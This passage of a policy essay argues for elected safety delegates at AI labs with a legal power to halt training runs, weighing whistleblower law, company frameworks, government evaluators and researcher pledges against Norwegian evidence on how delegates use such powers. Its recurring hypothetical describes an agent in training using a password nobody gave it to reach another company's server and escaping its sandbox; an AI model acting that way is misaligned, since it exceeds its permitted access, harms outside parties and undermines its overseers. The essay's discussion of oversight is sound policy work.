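The three-day deadline is meant to ensure that premise 5 holds. If the authority missed the deadline, the halt would have to continue, because otherwise the company could wait for it to lapse. As offshore, the company would have to report every halt, including those it settled with the delegate. The people at risk from an AI lab's work may have no connection to the company or the delegate, and neither should be able to bargain away those people's safety in private.

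Suppose an engineer notices on a Friday evening that an agent in training has used a password nobody gave it to reach another company's server. The engineer calls the delegate, who demands a halt to all training runs that use the same environment. Training runs that don't use tools continue. The engineer on duty saves a checkpoint, ends the agents' sessions and revokes their passwords. The delegate sends written reasons to the company and the authority.

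The head of the team replies that the server was a decoy the company had set up. If the logs confirm this, the delegate lifts the halt that night. If they don't, the authority has until Monday evening to decide, and it might let the training resume with the network connection switched off. Even if the server was a decoy, the delegate would not be liable for the lost weekend of training, as long as they raised the alarm honestly.

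## The case for placing the power to halt elsewhere

Instead of calling a delegate, an engineer who finds an AI agent on another company's server on a Friday evening could report the danger to a public official or to the executive in charge of safety, leave it to a government evaluator, or persuade colleagues to stop work together. Nearly everyone who has proposed a check on AI labs favours one of these routes over an elected delegate, and some influential people want no new check at all.

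### Protecting people who speak up

A mistaken report does little harm. If an engineer misreads a log, reporting it wastes an investigator's afternoon, while halting a training run leaves thousands of chips idle. The person reporting can also leave the decision about whether the danger justifies a halt to someone with a wider view of the company. Reports sometimes work, as when concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers led the company to delay GPT-6.1 Astra.

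On this view, reform should reduce what employees stand to lose by speaking up. Gantt, a Harvard law student who has argued for stronger protection, cites Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo spoke out about OpenAI even though the company had initially made equity worth about $1.7 million conditional on a promise not to disparage it.

California's older whistleblower law, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarised it, protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of law. That leaves a gap, because training a dangerous model may be legal. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, partly fills it by adding a chapter to the state's Labor Code.

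SB 53 covers fairly few people. According to Gantt, most of its protections apply to California employees of companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power, and only to those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". It is unclear exactly who fits that description, but contractors and outside auditors don't. An engineer who works on making training faster might have no protection under SB 53 for reporting an escaped agent, even if they saw it first.

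The law also covers few dangers. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken another part of the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also result from one of a few causes, such as the model giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The agent on the server has arguably evaded control, but a single intrusion would probably cause far less than $1 billion in damage.

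Within those limits, the protection is quite strong. Gantt notes that a company cannot use a non-disclosure agreement to avoid it. According to a bill digest from the news organisation CalMatters, large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, and an employee who wins a lawsuit over a violation can recover legal fees. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the channel and the duty to inform staff of their rights but thought the protections fell short.

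The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley, is much broader. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, including those outside AI labs. They could report any violation of federal law in developing or using AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal a model, or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Gantt gives the example of an employee who reveals that a chatbot contributes to psychotic episodes in its users, a harm that would probably not count as a catastrophic risk in California.

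The bill does not appear to have become law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) described federal AI legislation as largely stalled. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found that the labs' calls for regulation since mid-September had produced no new laws by 2 December.

A 2019 EU directive protects contractors, former staff and job applicants, as well as employees, when they report breaches of law, and the AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the act. But the directive may not cover someone who reports a danger that no rule forbids.

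Supporters of delegates can accept all of this, since a delegate would need the same protection from retaliation. They disagree about what should happen between the report and the decision. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that SB 53 requires the employer to update the person who reported a concern every month and to give officers and directors a summary every quarter. A director might first read about the escaped agent nearly three months later, when the training run could already be over. The employers' law firm Fisher Phillips, in The AI Report's *California's AI Transparency Law Redefines the Rules for Frontier Models*, described the law as a bet on "sunlight, not shutdown switches". That description seems fair, and supporters of delegates object to the law because it relies on disclosure rather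 than a power to halt work.

### Leaving the decision to the company

Managers can halt work for reasons that would not satisfy Norway's immediate-danger test. Anthropic postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. According to Stanton, chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay. A Norwegian-style delegate could not have ordered the delay, because the dangerous work had not started. Executives can also see how one run affects the others, so they may find a less disruptive way to remove the danger than a delegate who knows only one team.

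The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all rely on this kind of judgement, since each leaves decisions on training and release to executives or internal review bodies. None of the three companies is known to let an ordinary employee halt a training run that those executives or review bodies want to continue.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the company's directors, so it could in principle replace any who allowed executives to take too many risks. This gives it influence over who runs the company, but not much over a particular training run. The trust normally learns of a development decision afterwards, so to stop a run it would presumably have to persuade the board to overrule the chief executive while the run continued.

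A newer agreement adds checks inside the companies without changing who decides. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and have an independent outside auditor check it too. An independent board committee then receives all the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

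Such a committee could be valuable if it met quickly and was willing to insist on a halt. But *AISN #83*, an issue of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety's newsletter, describes the commitments as voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new legal requirements, so a company would break no law by leaving its committee without the power to stop a run.

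Amodei himself gives the best reply to this view. He wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, since one company's defection could endanger the public even if the rest were careful. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubted that Amodei should set the pace either. Karpf, who has spent years analyzing tech executives' manifestos, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

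The size of Anthropic's voluntary steps adds to the doubt. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) called this wholly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared the labs to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thought Anthropic was offering to slow to about 85. He optimistically supposed that six more generations of models would separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability, in which case the waits would total just 12 weeks.

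This criticism gives only limited support to the case for delegates. Häggström wants the whole enterprise to stop, but a delegate who had to point to an immediate danger could not make a company wait longer between generations of models. Delegates would be more useful against narrower problems, such as a manager restarting a run before anyone has explained why an agent escaped.

### Giving the power to government

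A government can bind every lab in a country at once, so a company that stops doesn't hand its lead to a domestic rival. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. Officials also answer to the public, including people outside the labs whom a model might harm, while an elected delegate answers to the lab's employees, many of whom own shares in it.

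Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, set out five principles for a federal law:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or deploy one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.
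3. Independent evaluators would work inside every frontier lab with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls.
4. A speed limit would prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement. One option is a waiting period, which VandeHei and Allen put at 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model may help build its successors.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

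The second principle goes further than a delegate's power in some ways. A government could block a training run before it began, and keep it blocked, over a danger that might take months to appear. It could also act on dangers to outsiders, which Norway's section 6-3 doesn't cover.

Amodei asked for a well-defined administrative process to prevent officials from using this power arbitrarily or secretly. That safeguard is sensible, but it takes time. If an evaluator finds the escaped agent on Friday and the agency needs ten days to hear both sides, the company could keep training for those ten days unless the law gave someone an interim power to stop it. A supporter of delegates would argue that a delegate's halt would cover this period. In Norway, public inspectors could halt offshore work from 1969, and the government still decided later to give delegates the power to do so.

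Congress could instead give the interim power to the evaluators. They would be inside the lab, would presumably own no shares in it, and would not depend on its managers for promotion. Supporters of delegates would probably find this alternative the hardest to answer. They could say that a handful of evaluators can't follow every team, and that reading a team's documents is a poor substitute for working on its systems every day. They could also ask who would choose the evaluators. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, had questioned the independence of METR, one such evaluator.

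Sacks mainly objects that Amodei's plan amounts to "regulatory capture", in which an industry's leading firms shape regulation to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen quoted his argument that assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when a lab sells a single family of models. A small company that adapts many models for individual customers would have to repeat the work for each model.

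The objection is partly about which companies the law should cover. In October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported on a post in which Sacks criticised a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The draft treated a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Sacks thought this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley as computing power grew, but he conceded that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. Congress could meet that concern with a higher threshold, or with a revenue test like the $500 million a year that SB 53 uses to define a large developer. But a higher threshold would exempt more small models, and VandeHei and Allen noted that safety advocates worry about those too, particularly the ones that anyone can download and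 strip of their safeguards.

Sacks's point about fixed costs is weaker against delegates. Norway requires a delegate in companies with as few as five employees, and the basic expense is a training course and some working hours. An expensive halt could still hurt a small company more than a large one, but only if its delegate found an immediate danger.

Neither approach would easily become US law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thought some Republicans might now be willing to cooperate.

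### Letting staff act together

Staff who stop work together don't need to prove any danger, immediate or otherwise. They can object to a military contract or to the direction of the whole company, and they don't need to wait for Congress to act. If staff at every lab stopped at once, no company would fall behind the others. Fear of falling behind is the reason executives most often give for not stopping alone.

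The nearest thing to this is happening at Google DeepMind, where two British unions have applied for a ballot and some staff have threatened "research strikes", which presumably means withholding research while remaining employed. The dispute is about military work, not halting a dangerous training run, but it could give researchers practice in acting together.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* has the most detailed plan for using that kind of pressure to slow AI. Each researcher would promise to walk away from work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at each frontier lab made the same promise. The provisional list of labs is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and two Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Walking away could mean taking a sabbatical, leaving without permission, or coming to work but doing only safety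 research.

A website would check that each signer works at one of the labs and publish only the number of signers at each lab, without naming the labs. This design addresses the problem that a researcher who stops alone takes a large personal risk and changes very little.

The proposal leaves the values of N and K open and suggests first surveying researchers to find out whether they would accept any version of the pledge. Its author is not in a position to organise the pledge. The proposal also concedes that there may be no completely safe way to verify a work email address without the employer finding out. It includes the Chinese labs, even though researchers there might face government scrutiny as well as lose their jobs.

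A pledge might be useful even if it were never triggered. A public count of researchers willing to give up months of work would be stronger evidence of concern than another open letter. If almost nobody signed, that would also be useful to know, because it would undercut the idea that researchers will restrain their own industry.

A commenter on the proposal doubted that a stoppage would achieve much if progress depends more on computing power than on researchers. They also estimated that the labs they considered untrustworthy were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would fail unless staff at companies such as xAI joined in. The proposal's author agreed that researchers may not have this much influence for much longer. As AI systems take over more of the research, a lab can keep going with fewer people.

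A delegate's power comes from the law rather than from the value of the delegate's labour, so it would not weaken in the same way. A lab that had automated nearly all its research would still have to stop if the delegate demanded it, although it would have fewer employees to elect a delegate or notice that something was wrong. The delegate could act within an hour, without risking a visa or unvested shares. American workers would also find it hard to win the same result by bargaining, since US labour law obliges employers to negotiate over pay, hours and working conditions but probably not over which models to train.

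Still, a delegate without organised colleagues could be isolated. Norway's delegates work alongside strong unions, which can run their training courses and sometimes appoint them. If staff at an AI lab can't organise well enough to hold a ballot, they may struggle to support a delegate who has just halted the company's most expensive project.

### Giving no one a new power

The Trump administration has come closest to this position. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the White House's terms for the labs as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves.

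Sacks has given the fullest argument for it. When Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for a slowdown in September, he replied that their companies set the pace, so the two could agree not to build superintelligence. Constantin reported that Sacks opposed a government approval process and an antitrust exemption, which he thought would let the labs form a cartel. In his view, market pressure and product liability already discipline the companies.

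Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm that its defective products cause. The case for relying on it is that managers who will pay for a disaster have good reason to prevent one, and should therefore control the decisions that might cause it. Giving a delegate some of that control could make it less clear who is responsible. After an accident, managers might point out that the delegate could have stopped the work and didn't.

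Europe is about to strengthen this incentive. From 9 December 2026, EU law will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person will have to show that the software was defective but not that the company was careless.

A supporter of delegates would reply that liability applies only after someone has been harmed. It also fits products better than training runs. If an agent escapes during training, the company hasn't sold anything yet, and the victim may never learn whose agent it was. No company could pay the damages from a large enough disaster. A delegate needn't dilute the employer's responsibility, because legislators can specify that the absence of a halt is no defence. Norwegian employers remain responsible for safety even though their delegates can stop the work.

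The simplest objection is cost. A halt leaves expensive chips idle, and under Norwegian rules the company could not recover the loss from a delegate who made an honest mistake. But the labs have recently chosen much longer delays. VandeHei and Allen put Anthropic's postponement of its next model at six weeks, 14 times as long as a three-day halt. The comparison is imperfect because engineers can use the chips for something else during a planned delay, but may not be able to during an unexpected halt. A frontier lab could probably afford a few mistaken halts a year. Frequent ones, or an authority that acts slowly, could be much more damaging.

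A delegate might also use the power for something other than safety. A team that wants larger share grants, for example, could falsely claim an "immediate danger" in the week before a major release, though no prominent opponent seems to have made this argument about AI delegates. Political motives would attract even more suspicion. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported that Sacks suggested the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had been "orchestrated". If a resignation can prompt that accusation, a delegate who halted a training run shortly before an election would certainly face it.

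Norwegian law addresses plain abuse, because a delegate who stops work for reasons unrelated to danger may have to pay damages. A quick ruling from an outside authority would also limit what anyone could gain from abusing the power. Mixed motives are harder to handle. Suppose a delegate at Google DeepMind opposes the company's military contracts and finds a real but minor fault in a model meant for a military customer. The delegate might sincerely think the fault is more dangerous than a colleague without those views would. The authority could overturn a mistaken halt, but the company would still lose a few days.

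The last argument is that a law letting American employees stop American training runs would do nothing to stop Chinese ones. Its main premise comes from Amodei, who isn't against new powers but thinks pausing AI development would be "infeasible and undesirable", partly because democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He proposes combining domestic regulation with strict controls on exporting chips to China, blocks on Chinese access to data centres abroad, and better protection of model weights and research secrets.

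The effect of a delegate's power on this competition depends on how long the halts last. If the American lead is a matter of months, a three-day halt would use up very little of it, but a series of halts lasting several weeks each could use up a good part. A halt could even help preserve the lead by keeping a model's weights from foreign rivals, if a delegate stopped a run because an intruder was copying them. The law would need to count stolen weights as a danger, though, which the Norwegian wording does not.

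## How often delegates stop work and what happens to them

In a survey by Andersen and colleagues, 21% of Norwegian safety delegates said they had stopped work because of danger to life or health in the previous two years, 76% said they had not, and the rest were unsure. The 803 delegates who answered the question came from all parts of the economy.

Norway keeps no register of delegates, so researchers cannot draw a random sample of them. Andersen's team first tried phoning companies and asking for the senior delegate, but switchboard staff often didn't know who that was. The team then used a commercial web panel that mirrors the Norwegian population, and by February 2025 it had questioned nearly every delegate on the panel. This was probably better than recruiting through delegates' own networks, which attract the keenest delegates. It is unclear whether the sample resembles delegates as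 a whole, because nobody knows how many there are or where they work.

The share of delegates who had stopped work also varied widely between workplaces. It was about 30% in private goods production, which covers farming, fishing, manufacturing, construction and energy. Many of the other delegates worked in government offices, schools and nurseries, where immediate danger is presumably rare. An AI lab is also an office, so under Norway's wording its delegates would probably have even less occasion to use the power.

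None of these findings includes a figure for offshore installations. Fewer than 40 people in the sample worked in oil, gas or energy, on land or at sea, and the researchers merged them into the wider category.

Construction delegates gave a similar answer ten years earlier. In *Verneombud i bygg og anlegg* (Bråten and Andersen, 2015), 31% of 240 delegates said they had stopped work in the previous two years. Unions commissioned the study and helped collect the delegates' contact details, and 36% of those invited replied. Delegates who are known to a union and answer a questionnaire are probably more active than most, so the 31% may be somewhat high for the industry.

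*Partner for arbeidsmiljø* (Torvatn, Forseth and Andersen, 2007) also reported 21% across many industries. Some of its respondents had volunteered to take part, and the researchers thought the figure was unlikely to hold for working life as a whole, so its match with the 2025 figure doesn't show that use has been stable.

### Why managers report fewer stops

Construction managers remember far fewer stops than delegates do. *Verneombudsordningen i en ny tid* (Bråten and Andersen 2017) reports a survey of 2,000 managers. Of the 777 who answered a question about delegates halting work, 11% said that a delegate in their company had done so in the past two years.

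Part of the gap comes from company size. Large firms were over-represented among the delegates who answered in 2015, and large firms have more stops. In companies with more than 50 employees, nearly one in four managers reported a stop.

But size can't be the whole explanation. A manager's answer covers a whole company, which may have dozens of delegates, so managers of large firms should report stops more often than individual delegates do. Bråten and Andersen suggest that delegates often halt a job on the spot, someone fixes the fault, and nobody tells the office. Nearly three-quarters of the companies had a system for recording delegates' stops, but they probably differ in how much they record in it.

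If a law relied on the company's own records, or required reports only of disputed halts, anyone later assessing whether such a power works in an AI lab could miss most of the halts. Norway's duty to notify Havtil of offshore stops also covers settled ones.

### What a stop usually looks like

Most stops seem to be small. Torvatn and colleagues wrote that delegates use the power "like a rapier and not like a club", trying to limit how long a stop lasts, how large an area it covers and how many people it affects. Their case studies also include partial stops, in which a delegate halted one operation while the rest of the job continued.

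Unapproved scaffolding is a common reason for stopping work on building sites. The delegates Bråten and Andersen interviewed for the 2017 study said it is usually fixed quickly. On one site in the 2015 study, the contractor's safety manager arranged the repair and then restarted the work. One delegate there had needed to use his power to stop work only once. He estimated that the company dealt with about 95% of the problems he raised, though occasionally it did nothing.

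Labour inspectors told Bråten and Andersen that they seldom go out to resolve a delegate's stop, although construction delegates do send them tips about unsafe sites. In the 2007 case studies, only some stops reached the inspectorate, mainly those where the delegate and the employer disagreed.

As a rough guess, if a frontier lab had 40 delegates who behaved like Norwegian delegates in general, about eight of them would stop work at least once in two years. At the rate for construction delegates, about twelve would. Few of these cases would reach the outside authority if the two sides settled them as readily as they do in Norway.

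AI labs might have fewer stops than building sites, but the stops might last longer and a larger share might go to the authority. A missing scaffold approval is easy to see, and everyone knows the remedy. If an AI agent has left its sandbox, the company may need days to find out how, and until then the delegate and the head of the team have little basis for agreement.

### How managers and colleagues react

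Andersen and colleagues asked the delegates who had stopped work how others responded:

| Reaction | Share of delegates who had stopped work |
|---|---|
| Colleagues disliked the stop | 44% |
| Colleagues were glad | About a third |
| Management responded positively | 22% |
| Management imposed sanctions | 20% |

The most worrying finding is that 20% of the delegates who had stopped work met with sanctions, since the law is meant to protect them from retaliation. But only about 170 delegates had stopped work, so the 20% represents about 34 people, and chance could have moved the figure by about six percentage points either way. "Sanctions" could also cover anything from a reprimand to the loss of a job.

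A delegate in the 2015 construction study described one of the milder consequences of stopping work. He was fairly new to the role when he had to close part of a site, and he didn't know whom to contact. He rang the project manager, who had no time to come and then told him off for closing it. He thought he would have handled it better with more training.

In the 2007 case studies, by contrast, Torvatn and colleagues heard that stops drew immediate displeasure from colleagues and supervisors but no reprisals afterwards. Their survey also suggested that managers generally accepted stops and sometimes applauded them, though the researchers acknowledged exceptions. Treatment may have worsened since then, but it is at least as likely that the 2007 study drew on delegates who were on unusually good terms with their managers. The researchers partly suspected this themselves, and noted that delegates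 depend so heavily on their managers' cooperation that some praise for the managers is to be expected.

Colleagues' disapproval was more than twice as common as sanctions in the 2025 survey. The law can do much less about it, because an employer who retaliates may have to pay compensation, but a delegate can't sue colleagues for being unfriendly. Delegates also need their colleagues' votes to serve another term. The pressure could be considerable in an AI lab, where colleagues may have spent months preparing a training run and own shares in the company.

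Stopping work can also improve a delegate's standing. Torvatn and colleagues included among the traits of effective delegates having built a power base by halting work or otherwise showing independence from management. A delegate's first stop may therefore be the hardest, because the delegate may not have that power base yet.

### The crane that nobody stopped

A researcher on the 2017 study happened to be present when delegates had good reason to stop work but didn't. The site was a cramped plot in the centre of one of Norway's largest cities, with five cranes in constant use. Several of the cranes were picking up radio commands from a nearby building site.

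The crane driver was supposed to raise a load but heard "down", which came from the other site, and lowered it. Nobody noticed the mistake until the load touched the toe of a worker's safety shoe. The researcher was on a safety round with delegates, safety managers and a representative of the client, the organisation paying for the building. Several workers asked whether the group had a radio that could reach the driver, but nobody did. The group said they would report the problem further up the system.

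The problem had been known for a week. Later that week the client demanded an immediate fix. The contractor's people on site said that they had asked for one and that head office had shown little interest in paying for it.

When the researcher asked the senior delegate whether he had ever used the power to stop work, he said he had been spared it so far. He and a fellow delegate had discussed it and had been "quite close", but the interference came and went, and he believed management now understood how serious it was. He also thought the price of closed radio channels was nothing compared with someone being crushed.

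Bråten and Andersen considered the danger obviously acute, which seems right. The other half of the immediate-danger test was arguably met too, because nobody had bought the closed channels that would have removed the danger, and lifting continued without them.

The senior delegate did not mention any fear of punishment. He knew about the power, understood the danger and got on well enough with management to raise it in a meeting. He seems to have held back because he hoped someone higher up would deal with it. He also had to judge an intermittent fault, and there was never an obvious moment to stop work.

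This is only one incident, but the same behaviour could often occur at an AI lab. Suppose agents in training occasionally reach a server they shouldn't, the security team has a ticket open, and a fix is due next week. A delegate could easily conclude that the company is taking the matter seriously and let the run continue. A legal power would not by itself prevent that. Writing down in advance which events require a stop might help, because the delegate wouldn't have to decide when to step in.

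### The dismissal at Nyhamna

The best-documented case of a delegate losing his job comes from Nyhamna, an onshore gas plant near Molde that Norske Shell operated. Nordrik, Falkum and Ingelsrud (2017), in *SAFEs forbundsundersøkelse 2016*, reconstructed it from more than 1,200 documents, interviews with 14 employees, and two interviews with management. The union SAFE commissioned the study and was a party to the conflict. Ten of the 14 employees were SAFE members, and the documents came from the delegates' and the union's files.

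The plant got a new senior delegate in 2013. Shell was introducing new management systems and reorganising the shifts, and he complained that managers weren't consulting employees as the law required. After a meeting with management and the regulator, he told the regulator that he feared reprisals.

In September 2014 he and the other delegates sent management a letter of concern. The two sides disagree about the meeting that followed. He says someone from human resources repeatedly asked whether he was being harassed. At first he said no, then he conceded that perhaps he was, if that was what they called it. Management says it received a complaint of bullying and harassment and had to act on it.

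Management was one side of the dispute, but it hired an outside lawyer to investigate and approved the terms of the investigation without the agreement of the employees' representatives. The company's top manager later told the researchers that this was unfortunate, if true. The lawyer's two reports rejected the harassment claim and strongly criticised both the delegate and SAFE.

Shell dismissed him in 2015 on eight grounds. One was that he kept up his accusations after the investigation rejected them, which the company described as conflict behaviour that could endanger safety. Another was that he had contacted the regulator in a dispute over releasing a fellow delegate from ordinary duties. The company also accused him of working for his own business while on sick leave, which he disputed with invoices, and of failing to answer an email that arrived while he was on holiday.

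Management told Nordrik and colleagues that the dismissal had nothing to do with his role as a delegate. That is hard to reconcile with Shell's reply to his legal claim, which cited his conduct as senior delegate as an aggravating factor. The lawyer who had carried out the investigation wrote that reply. The parties settled before the court hearing began, so no judge decided whether the dismissal was lawful.

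The conflict was mainly about consultation and the delegates' influence, so it does not show how Shell would have treated someone for halting work. But it does show that the two-year term does not protect a delegate whom the employer dismisses, because losing the job also ends the role. The delegate can sue, but that takes time, and if the case settles, the next delegate may still not know what the law protects.

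The trouble predated him. The leader of the union SAFE said in 2014 that he was visiting Nyhamna for the third time and had met different delegates each time. He believed that committed people withdrew after a short while because they feared being branded troublemakers. Management agreed that it had been hard to keep delegates in the role, but not about the reason. If he was right, a workplace can have few stops because the people most willing to call them have left the role.

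### Have delegates abused the power?

The Norwegian studies contain more complaints about too few stops than about too many. Safety managers and clients' representatives told Bråten and Andersen that they wished delegates would use the power more. These people pay for delays or have to explain them, so they would have good reason to complain if delegates were stopping work to win a pay dispute. Most managers in the accompanying survey were also fairly satisfied with their delegates.

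Torvatn and colleagues concluded that delegates used the power as the law intended, "neither more nor less". Their conclusion is weaker evidence because it rests largely on delegates' accounts of their own conduct, and few people would admit in an interview to stopping work on a false pretext.

People can also disagree about what counts as misuse. At Nyhamna, Shell argued that the senior delegate had not performed his role as the law required, while SAFE thought he had. An AI company could make a similar accusation against a delegate who kept halting training over a risk that its managers thought had been resolved. Misuse could be measured by counting how often the authority overturns a stop, but most Norwegian stops never reach the inspectorate, so the count would cover only disputed ones.

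AI delegates may not be as scrupulous. Halting a company's largest training run for three days would give a delegate much more to bargain with than halting work under an unapproved scaffold for an hour, so the temptation to use a stoppage as leverage would be greater.

### Restraint or fear

Most delegates go two years without stopping any work. They may be reserving this drastic measure for the rare cases that need it, or they may see such cases and stay silent because they fear what would happen to them.

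Much of the evidence is consistent with delegates using the power with restraint. They use it more in dangerous industries than elsewhere, as one would expect if they were responding to danger. They keep their stops narrow, and problems often get fixed without one. The power may also have an effect when it isn't used, because managers might fix a fault faster if they know that the person pointing it out could stop the job.

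There is stronger evidence of fear in the oil industry. Nordrik and colleagues surveyed members of SAFE, most of whom work offshore, and 2,196 responded. Among the delegates, 69% thought that delegates needed stronger job protection, and 37% felt that management resisted them more than it resisted other employees. Among members who had seen something blameworthy at work and kept quiet about it, 61% gave fear of consequences in their own job as a reason, and 73% gave the belief that nothing would be done.

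These figures are about speaking up, not stopping work. They may also make the industry look worse than it is. Only 31% of SAFE's members replied, and 72% of those had seen something blameworthy at work, compared with 44% of oil, gas and energy employees in a national survey the same year. But stopping work is more conspicuous than reporting a problem, so people who are afraid to report one are unlikely to find it easier to stop work.

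Many delegates may also lack the independence or confidence to act. In the 2015 construction survey, Bråten and Andersen found that management had picked about a quarter of the delegates, and that four in ten were also foremen or project managers. A delegate who is also responsible for meeting a deadline has a reason not to stop work. In the same survey, 12% said they fairly often faced situations where they found the risk hard to judge.

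Restraint probably explains most of the non-use in offices and schools, where there is seldom anything to stop. On building sites and at plants like Nyhamna, fear and misplaced trust in the chain of command must explain some of it. A count of stops can't show how much, because it doesn't distinguish delegates who never needed the power from those who needed it and didn't use it, like the senior delegate who let the cranes keep running. Researchers could get a better estimate by asking delegates whether they had ever seen a danger that justified a halt but let the work go on, and why.

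## Whether the power makes offshore work safer

Norwegian delegates do stop work, but that alone doesn't show that the power makes anyone safer. If a delegate stops work on an unapproved scaffold, the scaffold might have held anyway, or someone else might have noticed the problem an hour later. To find out whether the power prevents accidents, researchers would need to know how many would have happened without it. They can only estimate that number from industry trends, comparisons between workplaces and the histories of particular accidents.

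### What Havtil measures

Norway has unusually good data on offshore risk. Havtil measures that risk every year through RNNP, a Norwegian abbreviation for "risk level in Norwegian petroleum activities". RNNP began in 1999, after a period of low oil prices and cost-cutting in which unions and employers disagreed about whether the work was becoming more dangerous. Companies report incidents, maintenance backlogs and tests of safety equipment, and Havtil surveys the workforce every other year.

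Major accidents are too rare to show a trend, so RNNP counts near misses, such as gas leaks, ships on a collision course and losses of well control. It also combines them in a "total indicator" that gives more weight to incidents that could have killed more people.

Havtil (2026) reported no fatal accidents on the Norwegian shelf in 2025 and 32 near misses that could have become major accidents, the same number as in 2024. Of the 208 reportable injuries, 23 were serious. The table also includes figures on cranes, which a delegate can stop more easily than most things on a platform.

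| Offshore measure | 2025 | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses with major-accident potential | 32 | Stable since 2013, at a lower level than before |
| Well-control incidents | 15, one of them serious | Close to the level of 2018–2024 |
| Serious injuries per million hours worked | 0.53 | Slightly up on 2024, within the range expected from the previous ten years |
| Crane and lifting incidents per million relevant hours, fixed platforms | 4.8 | Lowest since 2016 |
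| Crane and lifting incidents per million relevant hours, mobile rigs | 7.4 | Highest since at least 2016 |

The crane figures come from Energidepartementet's *Sikkerhet og arbeidsmiljø i havindustriene på norsk sokkel* (2026), a report by a working group that the energy ministry appointed from unions, employers and Havtil. The group found that many indicators worsened up to 2017 and most improved from 2018 to 2025. A majority, including most of the unions, called the level of safety "stable and high".

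Two unions, SAFE and Fellesforbundet, dissented. They accepted RNNP as an important tool but thought it couldn't support a verdict of "high" on its own. They pointed to time pressure, thin staffing, heavy overtime, poorly mapped chemical exposure and a growing maintenance backlog, and argued that nobody knew how these problems might combine. Havtil's data support their concern about maintenance, showing that the backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed platforms, measured in hours, nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025.

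The total indicator has been lower since 2017 than in earlier years, and it fell in 2025. But the working group noted an unfavourable trend over the last four years, though it was too small to be statistically significant. It therefore seems safer to describe the recent record as stable than as improving.

### Why the trend says little about delegates

RNNP began years after even the delegates on floating rigs gained the power to halt work, so it has no data from a time when offshore delegates lacked it. The power also stayed the same while the indicators worsened before 2017 and improved afterwards, so it can't by itself explain either change.

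For about 15 years, Norway's Working Environment Act covered fixed platforms but not floating rigs. A researcher could in principle compare how injury rates on the two changed once the act covered the rigs too. But even a clear improvement on the rigs could not be attributed to the right to stop work alone, because the rest of the act took effect there at the same time, including working environment committees and the employer's wider duties.

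Some improvements have more specific explanations. After a run of serious collisions between platforms and their supply ships from 2004 to 2010, the regulator asked the industry to act, and companies studied the causes and changed their practices. Operators said that until 2023 the main cause of well-control incidents was misjudging the pressure in the rock. The industry has since developed better guidance on estimating it. Delegates may have contributed to both efforts, but neither depended on someone stopping work.

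Crane incidents are a better test, because a delegate can see a swinging load and stop the lift. In 2025 the rate of these incidents fell on fixed platforms and rose sharply on mobile rigs, although delegates have the same legal power on both. One year's figures could be due to chance, and companies may differ in how fully they report. Still, the difference suggests that staffing, equipment or the kind of work affects year-to-year changes in the rate more than the legal power does.

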